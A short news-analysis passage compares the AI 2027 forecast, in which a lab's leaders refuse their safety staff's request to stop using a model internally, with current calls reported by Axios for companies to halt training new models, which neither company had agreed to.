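AI 2027 predicts that in September 2027 a lab's safety staff will ask it to stop using a model internally, and its leaders will refuse because of competition. No public evidence shows that this has happened at a named lab. The people who told Axios that their companies should stop training new models are asking for something even harder, and neither company had agreed to it by early December.
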